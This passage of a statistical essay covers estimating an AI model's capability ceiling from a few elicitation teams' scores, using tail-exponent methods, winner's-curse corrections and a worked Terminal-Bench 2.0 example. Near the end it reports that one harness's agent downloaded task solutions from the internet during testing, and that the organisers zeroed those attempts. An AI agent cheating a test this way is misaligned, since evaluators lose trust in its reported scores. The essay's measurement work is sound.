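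The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumed exponent. If five teams draw from a 40-point range with a = 4, the best score falls short of the ceiling by 23.5 points on average, but the gap between the top two scores averages only 5.9. An analyst who assumes a = 1 will take that gap as the shortfall and so, on average, estimate a quarter of the true distance.

A limiting exponent of 1 isn't enough to justify the estimate either. The earlier example of a normal distribution cut off at 100 has that exponent at its ceiling. But with five teams, the best score averages 74.3 and the gap averages 5.3, so the estimated ceiling averages 79.6, not 100.

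### Why the estimate is imprecise even with the right exponent

If five scores are equally likely to fall anywhere in a 40-point range, the Robson–Whitlock estimate has a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 8.7 points. Reporting the best score as the ceiling gives the same error. The correction makes the estimate right on average, but it adds enough noise to offset the bias it removes.

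The gap helps in estimating the shortfall only because it gives a rough idea of the width of the range, which the analyst doesn't know. It carries no useful information about how lucky these particular teams were. Over many contests with the same range, the gap and the shortfall have a correlation of −0.2, so a larger gap tends to go with a slightly smaller shortfall.

According to Kijko and Singh, Cooke showed in 1979 that halving the correction, to a/2 times the gap, lowers the mean squared error. In the uniform example, this reduces the root-mean-square error from 8.7 to 7.6 points. In the running example with a = 1, it puts the ceiling at 76 instead of 78. But the estimate is then too low on average, which is a drawback when setting a safety margin.

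Robson and Whitlock also derived versions that use more of the scores. With the top three, the estimate is three times the best score, minus three times the second-best, plus the third-best. In the running example, this is 222 − 210 + 66 = 78 again. But if the third-best team had scored 60 instead of 66, the estimated ceiling would be 72, below the best score of 74. Kijko and Singh note that the general formula allows this.

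### An upper limit from the top two scores

The distribution of r also gives an upper limit on the shortfall. The shortfall is r/(1 − r) times the gap, so it is at most K times the gap whenever r is at most K/(K + 1). This has probability (K/(K + 1))^a. Setting the probability to 0.95 and solving for K gives

K = 1/(0.95^(−1/a) − 1)

With a = 1, K is 19, so an analyst can be 95% confident that the shortfall is at most 19 times the gap between the top two scores. The next table applies the formula to the running example at 95% and lower confidence levels.

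| Tail exponent a | Estimated ceiling | 95% multiple of the gap | Upper limit on the ceiling, 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76 | 9.3 | 75.3 | 81.1 | 111 |
| 1 | 78 | 19 | 78 | 90 | 150 |
| 2 | 82 | 38 | 83.7 | 108 | 228 |
| 4 | 90 | 77 | 95.1 | 144 | 384 |

Every 95% limit is above 100, so none of them adds to what the analyst knew before the contest. At 80% confidence, only the limits for a = 0.5 and a = 1 are informative.

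The multiple is 19 however many teams there are, because the calculation uses only the top two scores. More teams still help, because the gap between those scores tends to shrink. If scores are distributed uniformly over a 40-point range, the 95% limit is on average 127 points above the best score with five teams and 69 points above it with ten. It would take 75 teams to bring that average down to 10 points.

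Kijko and Singh report that the multiple of 19 gives exactly 95% confidence when scores are uniformly distributed. The true confidence is lower if higher scores are rarer than lower ones, and higher if they are more common. For the normal distribution cut off at 100, the limit calculated from five teams' scores is at least 100 in only about 80% of contests.

A 95% limit that looks informative is also less than 95% reliable. If five teams' scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 42 to 82, the limit falls below 100 in only 16% of contests, those where the top two scores happen to be close. These include every contest in which the limit is wrong, which is 5% of the total. So when the limit is below 100, it is below the true ceiling about a third of the time. The limit is still right in 95% of contests overall because it is very high in most contests where it exceeds 100.

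### What an assumption about all the scores buys

The top two scores alone give little information about the width of the range. An analyst who assumes a shape for the whole distribution can also use the lowest score.

Suppose that all the scores are spread evenly over a range whose ends are unknown. Given the lowest score, the other n − 1 scores are spread evenly between it and the ceiling. They all fall within the bottom fraction u of that stretch with probability u^(n−1). Setting this to 0.05 gives a limit that holds with 95% confidence:

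ceiling ≤ lowest score + (best − lowest) × 0.05^(−1/(n−1))

The multiplier is 4.47 for three teams, 2.11 for five and 1.40 for ten. In the running example, the lowest of the five scores is 52 and the best is 22 points higher, so the ceiling is at most 52 + 22 × 2.11, or about 98.5.

This multiplier shrinks quickly as teams are added, unlike the multiple of the top-two gap. With ten teams and a 40-point range, the limit averages 13 points above the best score, compared with 69 points for the gap-based method.

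The extra precision comes entirely from the assumption. The table shows how the estimate changes if the power rule holds over the whole range but with a different exponent. The estimates in the second column use the earlier product formula for n − 1 teams, with the lowest score as the bottom of the range. With a = 2, for example, the best of four teams falls short by an average of 0.406 of the width. The 22 points between the lowest and best scores are then the other 0.594, so the shortfall is about 15 points.

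| Exponent over the whole range | Estimated ceiling from the highest and lowest scores | 95% upper limit with that exponent | How often the uniform limit would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.6 | 82.5 | 99% |
| 1 | 79.5 | 98.5 | 95% |
| 2 | 89.1 | 132 | 73% |
| 4 | 109.6 | 201 | 27% |

The limit exceeds 100 if the exponent is above 1.04. Nobody can know the exponent of a five-team contest that precisely, so 98.5 should not be reported as a finding about the model. The estimate of 109.6 in the last row is impossible on a test marked out of 100, so either the exponent is below 4, the power rule does not hold for scores as low as 52, or the five scores are unrepresentative.

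Palaeontologists use the same limit to estimate when a lineage began. Older fossils may remain undiscovered, so the oldest known fossil gives only a minimum age, just as the best score gives only a minimum for the ceiling. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* (Marshall, 2019) applies the formula to the earliest human ancestors after the split from chimpanzees. The fossils come from four places, and the oldest is 6.5 to 7.5 million years old, depending on how it is dated. The gap between the oldest and youngest is therefore 2.1 to 3.1 million years, which puts the 95% limit on the lineage's age at 10.1 to 12.8 million years.

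Marshall also shows how much the limit depends on fossils being spread evenly. The sand dollar *Mellita*, a flat relative of the sea urchin, has fossils from at least ten places on the Atlantic coast of the United States, the oldest about 4 million years old. The formula gives a limit of about 5 million years. But *Mellita* lives only on sand, and the rocks of that coast have long gaps and a muddy layer where nobody would expect to find it. When Marshall measured the fossil record in thickness of sandstone instead of years, the limit doubled to about 10 million years. Fossils also generally become harder to find towards a lineage's origin, because its first members were few and lived in a small area. Team scores likewise become rarer near the ceiling when the tail exponent is high.

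### Why the method worked for German tanks

The best-known success of the uniform assumption comes from the Second World War, when the Allies estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If the numbers start at 1 and every tank is equally likely to be captured, the estimated total is the highest serial number, plus the highest serial number divided by how many tanks were captured, minus 1. Four tanks numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60 give an estimate of 60 + 15 − 1 = 74.

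For August 1942, serial numbers put monthly production at 327 tanks, while conventional intelligence put it at 1,550. German records later showed 342.

The uniform assumption was close to true for the tanks because the factories numbered components in unbroken sequences and a tank's number had little to do with its chance of capture. The lower end of the range was also known. Team scores have none of these properties. In particular, no process places one team at each score up to the ceiling.

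The estimate also depends on the assumed lower end of the range. If an analyst assumed the five scores were spread evenly from 0, as in the tank problem, the estimated ceiling would be 74 × 6/5, or 88.8, instead of 79.5. Scores that all lie between 52 and 74 fit that range poorly, but an analyst might not notice the poor fit if the scores were fewer or more scattered.

### Making the assumptions explicit with a prior

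In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst assigns a probability to each ceiling and exponent before seeing the scores (the prior), then uses the scores to update those probabilities. The analyst can combine several exponents instead of picking one, and can use the fact that no score exceeds 100.

For the running example, suppose the power rule holds from the lowest score upwards. Given that the lowest score is 52, the probability density of the other four is proportional to

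a⁴ × [(c − 61)(c − 66)(c − 70)(c − 74)]^(a−1) / (c − 52)^(4a)

for any ceiling c above 74. For the prior, let the exponents 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 be equally likely, and let every ceiling up to 100 be equally likely whatever the exponent. Multiplying the prior by the density and adding up over all ceilings between 74 and 100 gives the updated probabilities.

The posterior median for the ceiling is 79, and the 95th percentile is 97. The probability of a ceiling above 85 is 30%. The four exponents each had a prior probability of 25%, and their posterior probabilities are 32%, 39%, 24% and 4%. The scores make a = 4 less likely partly because that exponent fits them best with ceilings above 100, which the prior rules out.

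These numbers depend heavily on the prior, as other reasonable choices show.

| Prior exponents, equally likely | Highest ceiling allowed | Median ceiling | 95th percentile | Probability of a ceiling above 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 100 | 77 | 92 | 15% |
| 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 | 100 | 79 | 97 | 30% |
| 2 and 4 | 100 | 89 | 99 | 69% |
| 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 | 90 | 77 | 88 | 15% |

Two analysts who agree on the data and the method can therefore put the chance of a ceiling above 85 at 15% or at 69%, depending on whether they think the best techniques are common knowledge. With a fixed exponent, the chance ranges from 5% for a = 0.5 to 96% for a = 4. The last row, which allows no ceiling above 90, might suit an analyst who believes that a tenth of the answer keys are wrong. Its 95th percentile of 88 mostly reflects that limit.

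In the simulations in *Estimation and uncertainty quantification for extreme quantile regions* (2019), a strongly informative prior also heavily influenced Bayesian estimates of a distribution's tail. An analyst with good reasons for a prior should still use it, but should publish it next to the answer, with at least one alternative that a critic would choose.

Fitting the ceiling and exponent without a prior does not work. When a is below 1, the density above grows without limit as c approaches 74, so the best fit is always a ceiling equal to the best score. *Maximum Penalized Likelihood Estimation for the Endpoint and Exponent of a Distribution* avoids this by adding a penalty, which yields an estimate whenever the top two observations differ. Even with a = 1, the density is highest at a ceiling of exactly 74, since a lower ceiling packs the same scores into a narrower range. Kijko (2012),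 in *On Bayesian procedure for maximum earthquake magnitude estimation*, says the fundamental problem with the Bayesian procedure then used for earthquakes is that the range of possible observations depends on the unknown maximum.

Some methods do learn the shape from the data. *Adaptive credible intervals on stratigraphic ranges when recovery potential is unknown* (Wang, Everson and colleagues, 2016) estimates the age limits of a fossil group together with how the chance of finding fossils changes over time. In the paper's simulations, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should in a variety of situations. But little can be learned about the shape from five scores. In the example above, they only moved the probabilities of the first three exponents from 25% each to between 24% and 39%.

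### What 250 earthquakes could and could not settle

Gas extraction causes earthquakes at the Groningen field in the Netherlands, and estimates of their maximum possible magnitude give an idea of how these methods do with far more data. The Dutch meteorological institute put this maximum at 3.3 in 1995, 3.8 in 1998 and 3.9 in 2004. An earthquake of magnitude 3.6 exceeded the first estimate in 2012.

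*Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues, 2017) applied nine methods to 250 earthquakes recorded at the Groningen gas field up to the end of 2016. The estimates ranged from 3.61 to 3.80, with the Robson–Whitlock estimate at 3.70, but the 90% upper limits went as high as 4.50. That highest limit is the largest recorded magnitude plus 9 times the gap between the two largest. The multiplier at 90% confidence is 9 whether there are 250 earthquakes or five.

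Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right, because they can all err in the same direction. In simulations with a true maximum of 4.5, eight of the nine methods underestimated it on average. At a 2016 workshop, experts who could also draw on geology gave a range of 3.8 to 5.0.

Three to ten team scores are far too few for a general extreme-value fit, which estimates the exponent, the scale and the ceiling from the data and so needs many observations close to the ceiling. For the Groningen earthquakes, Beirlant and colleagues found clear signs of an upper limit only when they used at least the 75 largest.

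Other seismologists doubt that such records can settle the question. Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues (2014), in *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?*, conclude that we cannot test for it with earthquake catalogues, though long-term geological data can reduce the uncertainty. Zöller and Holschneider (2016) reach a similar conclusion in *The earthquake history in a fault zone tells us almost nothing about mmax*, where mmax is the maximum magnitude.

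According to Beirlant and colleagues, Zöller and Holschneider have also estimated the largest earthquake to expect within a set period. The equivalent for elicitation is the best score to expect after a set number of further teams, which depends much less on the exponent than the ceiling does. In the running example, the expected gain from five more teams is the estimated shortfall multiplied by the fraction of it they would remove. Adding this gain to the best score so far gives an expected best of ten teams of 75.4, 75.8, 76.1 or 76.3 for exponents of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, while the estimated ceiling runs from 76 to 90. A higher exponent puts the ceiling further away but also slows the approach to it, and the two effects nearly cancel. The forecast is still affected by noise in the gap. If the gap had been 8 points, each predicted gain would have doubled.

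### A procedure for a small set of scores

An analyst with three to ten scores can proceed as follows.

1. Start from the range of exponents chosen before the contest, or the default of 0.5 to 4.
2. Calculate the top-two gap. If it is zero, or no larger than one or two test items, give no estimate of the ceiling, because every method based on the gap would then put the ceiling at or near the best score.
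3. Multiply the gap by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, or by whichever exponents are in the range, and add each result to the best score. Replace anything above the top of the scale with the top of the scale.
4. Calculate the 95% upper limit for the same exponents. If it is above the top of the scale for any exponent in the range, report that the scores set no useful upper limit.
5. Use the uniform-range limit only if there is a reason, apart from the scores themselves, to expect an even spread. State the assumption in the same sentence as the number.
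6. If a decision depends on a threshold, find the exponent at which the estimated ceiling reaches it. In the running example, a threshold of 85 is 11 points above the best score, or 2.75 times the gap, so the estimate reaches it at an exponent of 2.75.

For the five scores in the example, the report could read: "The best of five teams scored 74. We estimate a ceiling between 76 and 90 for teams of this kind, depending on how rare near-ceiling teams are. We cannot rule out a ceiling of 100 from these scores. We expect five more such teams to raise the best score to about 76, but this forecast is based on a single gap of 4 points."

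## Correcting the best score for luck

The methods so far treat every team score as exact. But an agent rarely gets the same score twice on the same tasks, because models choose their outputs partly at random. A team's true score is the average its finished agent would get over endless runs on the same tasks, and from here on the ceiling refers to true scores. The top team usually had good luck as well as a good agent, so its score tends to be higher than its true score, an effect called the winner's curse.

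### The winner's curse among equal teams

Suppose five teams have all reached the model's ceiling, a 70% chance of success on each of 100 independent trials. The standard error of each team's score, or the typical size of its random error, is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. The expected best of five normal draws is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best measured score averages about 75 although every team's true score is 70. This excess is due entirely to luck and grows with the number of teams, averaging 3.9 points with three teams, 5.3 with five and 7.1 with ten.

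Ordinary confidence limits don't account for picking the best score. For one team chosen in advance, the score minus 1.645 standard errors is a lower limit on the true score with 95% confidence. For the best of five equally good teams, that limit is too high whenever any of the five errors exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which happens in 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, of contests. With ten teams, it happens in 40%.

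### Luck in the tasks and luck in the runs

The 4.6 points combine luck in the organiser's choice of tasks with luck in how each run went. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a model's results into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to random variation in the model's answers.

For example, suppose an agent always solves 60 of 100 tasks, never solves 20, and solves the other 20 half the time. Its true score on these tasks is 70. Only the 20 uncertain tasks vary between runs, so its measured score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the organiser drew a new set of 100 tasks from the same source, the agent's true score would vary with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The score from a single run on a new set would have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, because the two variances add.

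An easy set of tasks raises every team's score and gives no team an advantage. If all five teams had agents like this one, the winner's score would exceed its true score by 2.6 points on average, instead of 5.3. The choice of tasks introduces error only when someone generalises beyond them, for instance by using the ceiling on 100 hacking tasks to estimate the ceiling on hacking as a whole.

Teams do not share all of their task luck, since a task set may happen to suit one team's harness. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured the correlation between the sampling errors of different models' scores on a public leaderboard. It was 0.50 between models from different providers, and averaged 0.66 to 0.86 within families of variants of one base model. A correlation of ρ multiplies the winner's expected excess by √(1 − ρ), so the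 5.3 points would fall to 3.8 at a correlation of 0.50, and to between 2.0 and 3.1 within those families. Nobody has published the correlation for elicitation teams, which share a model but build different harnesses.

The luck that entrants don't share can still matter near the top of a leaderboard. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated its effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the entries on it, and recorded how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. Their correction is the average excess, rescaled to the full number of tasks. In simulations with known true scores, it reduced the average overstatement of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21.

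The corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where 173 combinations of model and harness attempted 500 software tasks, the two leaders tied at 79.2% and the correction was 0.9 points. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues worked from recorded answers without rerunning the agents, so their corrections don't separate luck in the tasks from luck in the runs.

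### Measuring run-to-run luck

An organiser can measure run-to-run luck by running each team's finished agent several times on the same tasks. Any difference between two runs of one agent is due to luck, because the agent and the tasks are the same. With two runs per team, the organiser can estimate the variance of a single run's score by adding up the squared differences between each team's two scores and dividing by twice the number of teams.

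Suppose the organiser of the running example did this on a practice set of similar tasks, and the five teams' pairs of scores differed by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points. The squared differences sum to 90, so the variance is 90/10 = 9 and the standard deviation is 3 points. Five pairs give only a rough estimate. If the errors are normal and equally large for every team, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 1.9 to 7.4 points.

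Published measurements of how much scores vary between repeated runs differ with the size of the test. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and interpret images, reports standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6 across three complete runs. When an AI judge marked the same recorded runs three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79, so some of the variation may come from the marking. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), two evaluations of one trained model differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 points on one with 50 tasks.

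A single standard deviation can mislead if agents sometimes fail completely. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) notes that a run can finish without making a genuine attempt, for instance because the agent used the wrong specialist model. The paper therefore reports how often this happens separately from how much the scores of genuine attempts vary.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of 99 Python problems, recommends a pilot of two or three runs and then using the rest of the budget on more problems. This is good advice for estimating general ability, but further runs are more useful for estimating the ceiling on a fixed set of tasks, because they reduce the effect of luck on which team scores highest.

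### Running the winner again

The simplest correction is to discard the winning score and run the winner's agent again. Suppose the team that scored 74 averages 72 over four new runs. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 3 points, the standard error of that average is 1.5 points. The new average is free of the winner's curse because the new runs played no part in choosing the winner. Including the original 74 in the average would bring back some of the upward bias.

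A run on held-out tasks corrects for tuning to the original tasks, unlike a fresh run on the same tasks. Xu and colleagues split each of their benchmarks in half at random 200 times, picking the winner on one half and scoring it again on the other. The winning scores were too high by an average of 2.38 points, or 0.73 after the researchers applied their correction. There are usually few held-out tasks, so the new score is imprecise. At a success rate of 70%, one run on 30 tasks has a standard error of 8.4 points. Neither kind of rerun exposes an agent that cheats every time.

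The original runner-up may have the higher true score, so it makes sense to rerun the top two or three teams. Choosing the highest of the new averages would bring back the winner's curse, but it would be smaller because an average of four runs has half the error of one run.

### Shrinking the score toward the team average

If reruns are impossible, an analyst can move the best score toward the average score of all the teams. How far to move it depends on the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between teams.

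The five scores in the running example have a mean of 64.6 and a variance of about 73. Run-to-run luck accounts for 9 of that variance, so real differences between teams account for the other 64, or 88%. The best score is 9.4 points above the mean, and 88% of 9.4 is 8.2, so the corrected score is 72.8. If true scores and errors are both normally distributed, there is a 19% chance that the team that scored 70 is truly better than the team with the best score.

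The corrected score depends on the run-to-run standard deviation, which is uncertain. The ends of its 95% interval, 1.9 and 7.4 points, give corrected scores of 73.5 and 67.0. The formula also does not account for the uncertainty in the variance between teams, which is estimated from only five scores. The James–Stein estimator allows for this and shrinks the best score less, to 73.4.

Shrinkage can be wrong for a team that has found a rare technique. If the scores were 52, 53, 54, 55 and 74, the same formula would lower the best score to 72.3. But a team that leads by 19 points when the noise is 3 did not need luck to win, so there is little reason to expect its score to be too high. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should rerun such a team's evaluation instead of shrinking its score.

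### Confidence limits that allow for the selection

Statisticians have developed confidence limits that remain valid when the winner is chosen by its score. The table shows several of them for the running example, assuming independent normal errors with a known standard deviation of 3 points. Each number is a 95% lower confidence limit on the winner's true score, but the ordinary limit has 95% confidence only for a team chosen in advance.

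| Method | Second-best score of 60 | Second-best score of 70 | Second-best score of 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Simultaneous | 67.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| Conditional | 69.1 | 66.4 | 46.9 |
| Hybrid | 68.9 | 66.6 | 64.8 |

The simultaneous method sets a limit for every team, low enough that all five limits hold together 95% of the time, so the winner's limit is valid whichever team wins. This requires subtracting 2.32 standard errors instead of 1.645. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that simple versions of this method ignore how obvious the winner is.

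The conditional method takes the win as given and measures how surprising the winning score is among scores high enough to win. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes the method in terms of p-values. A team's p-value is the probability of scoring at least as high as it did if its true score were some value θ. The method rejects θ as too low only if the winner's p-value is less than 5% of the next smallest. When the top two scores are close, their p-values are too, so the method can reject only very low values of θ. With a second-best score of 73, the limit drops to 46.9.

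*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) prevents this by combining the two approaches into a hybrid. The version in the table uses a tenth of the allowed 5% error to set a very cautious simultaneous limit, 64.7 here, and the final limit cannot fall below it. The drawback is that the hybrid limit stays slightly below the ordinary one even when the winner is far ahead.

For most small contests, the simultaneous limit is a reasonable choice because it is easy to calculate and explain. When the analyst has only a rough estimate of the noise, as here, all these limits should be lower.

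### How luck and shortfall offset each other

The winner's true score is usually below the ceiling, but luck usually raises its measured score, and either effect can be larger. If five teams' true scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 42 to the ceiling of 82, and the run-to-run standard deviation is 3 points, the best measured score averages 75.8. If the true scores instead fall within 10 points of the ceiling and the standard deviation is 4.6, the best measured score averages about 1.3 points above the ceiling.

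The best measured score can therefore exceed the model's ceiling, so it is not a certain lower bound on that ceiling. In the 42-to-82 example, this happens in 14% of contests with five teams, 26% with ten and 95% with a hundred. With a hundred teams, some team near the ceiling will almost certainly have a lucky run.

Noise also distorts the gap between the top two scores. If five teams are equally good and each score has a standard error of 4.6 points, the gap averages 3.1 points although the true gap is zero. An analyst who multiplied that gap by a tail exponent of 4 would put the ceiling about 12 points above a score that is already 5 points too high. In the running example, the difference between two teams' scores has a run-to-run standard deviation of 4.2 points, more than the 4-point gap.

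The expected gain is still the average gap divided by n, but this is now the gain in the best measured score. With the five equal teams, the fifth team adds 0.6 points to the measured best and nothing to the true best. In the earlier budget example, a new team had to add 0.6 points to be worth its cost, so an organiser could pay for a team that raises the best measured score only by luck.

One rough remedy is to shrink the top two scores before estimating the ceiling. In the running example they become 72.8 and 69.3, a gap of 3.5 points. For exponents of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the estimated ceilings fall from 76, 78, 82 and 90 to 74.6, 76.3, 79.8 and 86.9. These estimates are probably a little low, because shrunken scores are somewhat less spread out than true scores. The choice of exponent still affects the estimates much more than the correction does.

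### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about luck and selection in AI testing concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many private variants there and publish only the best result. It identified 27 that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

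To see what this could achieve, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap. If the reported margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, a difference of 17 points or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The 17-point gap is therefore an example of the luck a company could exploit, but one pair gives little information about the average gain.

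The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' simulation showed a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although their summary of findings gives 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, objects that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with luck in the votes.

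An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* separates the gain due to luck from the gain due to real differences between variants. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, it calculates a gain of 17.7 points, all from luck. It uses the √(2 log n) approximation, whereas the exact expected maximum of 50 normal draws gives 14.3 points, fairly close to LMArena's figure. If the variants' true ratings also have a standard deviation of 20 points, the appendix gives a total gain of about 56 points. The exact value is 47, of which 43 come from finding a better variant and 4 from luck.

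So the operators are right that most of the gain in the second case is real. But the ranking can still be unfair, because a company that may submit only one variant cannot make that gain. In elicitation, the real part of the gain is the reason to recruit several teams, and only the part due to luck needs correcting.

LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The site, now called Arena, still lets developers test private variants under its April 2026 policy, and it marks the scores of models tested this way as preliminary until they receive enough fresh votes after release. Fresh votes remove the luck from a score only if they replace the old ones. If 2,000 fresh votes were averaged with 3,000 old ones, about three-fifths of the luck would remain.

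The same selection can happen within a team. If a team runs one finished agent 20 times and submits the best result, and the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, the submitted score will on average be 5.6 points above the agent's mean. Trying many similar agents inflates the score less than trying the same number of independent ones. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are. Outsiders usually don't know how many attempts a team made or how similar they were, so the organiser should collect the finished agents and do the scored runs itself.

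## Three real sets of team scores worked through

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a public test of 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into an isolated computer system. When the agent stops or runs out of time, a program checks whether it has done the task. Entrants usually attempt every task five times, so a score is the percentage of 445 attempts that succeed. Entrants may not change the time, memory or processors that the organisers set for each task.

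In early 2026, many developers ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on this test in their own harnesses. Their scores are about the closest thing in public data to a contest between elicitation teams working on one model.

### Ten harnesses running Claude Opus 4.6

| Harness | Submitted in 2026 | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode | March | 79.8 | ±1.6 |
| Capy | March | 75.3 | ±2.4 |
| Terminus-KIRA | February | 74.7 | ±2.6 |
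| MAYA-V2 | March | 72.1 | ±2.2 |
| TongAgents | February | 71.9 | ±2.7 |
| Droid | February | 69.9 | ±2.5 |
| Crux | February | 66.9 | not given |
| Mux | February | 66.5 | ±2.5 |
| Terminus 2 | February | 62.9 | ±2.7 |
| Claude Code | not given | 58.0 | not given |

Nine of these scores come from Codesota's *Terminal-Bench*, which copied the top of the official leaderboard on 27 April 2026. Claude Code's score comes from *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which also took it from the official leaderboard. Seven other scores are identical in both lists. ForgeCode's score is 81.8 in the earlier list and 79.8 in the later one, for reasons discussed below. Some low-scoring harnesses may be missing, because Codesota copied only some of the entries below thirtieth place.

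The entries are only roughly exchangeable, because some teams were known to be trying harder than others. Terminus 2 is the organisers' own baseline and Claude Code is a general product, whereas ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter* describes assigning an engineer to work only on this test.

It is also unclear whether all ten ran exactly the same model. The attempt records analysed in *Terminal Bench 2.0* (simonw, 2026) list Crux's model as Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from May 2025. That label may be a mistake, since no harness that Codesota lists with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 46.5. Droid's attempts date from 29 and 30 January, a week before Anthropic announced Opus 4.6, so Droid may have used a pre-release version.

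Crux's score also depends on how we count attempts with no recorded result. Crux passed 272 of 445 attempts, or 61.1%, and its score rises to about 67% only if we leave those attempts out. Droid's published score counts such attempts as failures.

These doubts matter little here because both harnesses are in the lower half of the list. Dropping them would leave the two highest scores unchanged and raise the last team's estimated gain only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.56 points. An error of the same size in one of the top two scores would change every estimate of the ceiling.

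### What the ten scores give

If an eleventh team is exchangeable with the first ten, it has at most a 9% chance of scoring above 79.8. If the teams are also independent, we can be 95% confident that at most 26% of such teams would beat that score.

The average best score over all groups of three harnesses is 75.3, and over all groups of five it is 77.2. An evaluator who picked three of these harnesses at random would therefore fall 4.5 points short of the best of the ten on average, and one who picked five would fall 2.6 points short. An evaluator who used only Claude Code, the model developer's own harness, would fall 21.8 points short.

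The gap between the top two scores is 4.5 points, so the estimated gain from the tenth team is 4.5/10, or 0.45 points. Under the power rule, an eleventh team would add slightly less, between 0.35 and 0.40 points for exponents from 0.5 to 4.

Nobody chose a range of exponents before these scores appeared, so the default of 0.5 to 4 applies. Multiplying the gap by the exponent and adding the result to 79.8 gives an estimated ceiling of 82.1 for an exponent of 0.5, 84.3 for 1, 88.8 for 2 and 97.8 for 4. All four 95% upper limits are above 100, and the lowest is 121, so the ten scores set no useful upper limit on the ceiling.

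Run-to-run luck is small compared with the differences between harnesses. The published margins imply a standard error of about 1.2 points for a typical entry, while the ten scores have a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Luck accounts for about 4% of the variance, so correcting for it by shrinking the best score towards the average lowers that score by only 0.4 points.

The separate passes through the test support this. In five passes, Droid solved between 61 and 64 of the 89 tasks, and Mux between 57 and 62. Averaging the five passes reduces this variation a good deal. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

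Luck matters more when two scores are close. Capy and Terminus-KIRA differ by 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the two harnesses were equally good, luck alone would separate their scores by about 1.4 points on average.

### Forecasting the March scores from the February ones

The submission dates allow a small test of the methods. At the end of February, the list contained six dated entries, with a best score of 74.7 and a second-best of 71.9. The 2.8-point gap puts the estimated ceiling between 76.1 and 85.9 for exponents from 0.5 to 4.

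Three more harnesses arrived in March. If all nine teams were exchangeable, there was a one in three chance that a newcomer would take the lead. The expected best score of the nine was between 75.4 and 75.7, depending on the exponent. ForgeCode then scored 79.8, more than 4 points above the forecast.

If we leave ForgeCode out because of the doubts about its score, only two newcomers remain, and the forecast is 75.2 to 75.4. The actual best score was Capy's 75.3. (Claude Code's date is unknown, but counting it as a February entry changes these forecasts by about 0.1 points at most.)

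This success is only weak evidence for the method. With an exponent of 1, the method predicts that two more teams will add two-ninths of the gap. Any gap from 0 to 5 points would have produced a forecast between 74.7 and 75.8, so the forecast was bound to be close to 75.3. The same range of gaps would have put the ceiling anywhere from 74.7 to 79.7.

### What changes without the top entry

ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing a file of instructions for itself. In an undated statement, Terminal-Bench's organisers report that in several attempts the agent downloaded the task's solution from the internet and put it in this file. They changed the scores of those attempts to zero.

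The rescoring probably explains ForgeCode's drop from 81.8 to 79.8. The two-point drop corresponds to about nine of 445 attempts, although the organisers did not publish the number. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the original 81.8 from ForgeCode's public code, and suggest that the score depended on components outside that code.

An analyst could defend keeping the 79.8 or dropping it. If the organisers found every downloaded solution, the agent's unaided score lies between 79.8 and 81.8, since it might have solved some of the tasks it downloaded solutions for on its own. If they missed some, the unaided score could be lower than 79.8. It therefore makes sense to calculate everything with and without the 79.8.

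| | All ten harnesses | Without ForgeCode |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 69.8 | 68.7 |
| Expected best of three | 75.3 | 73.4 |
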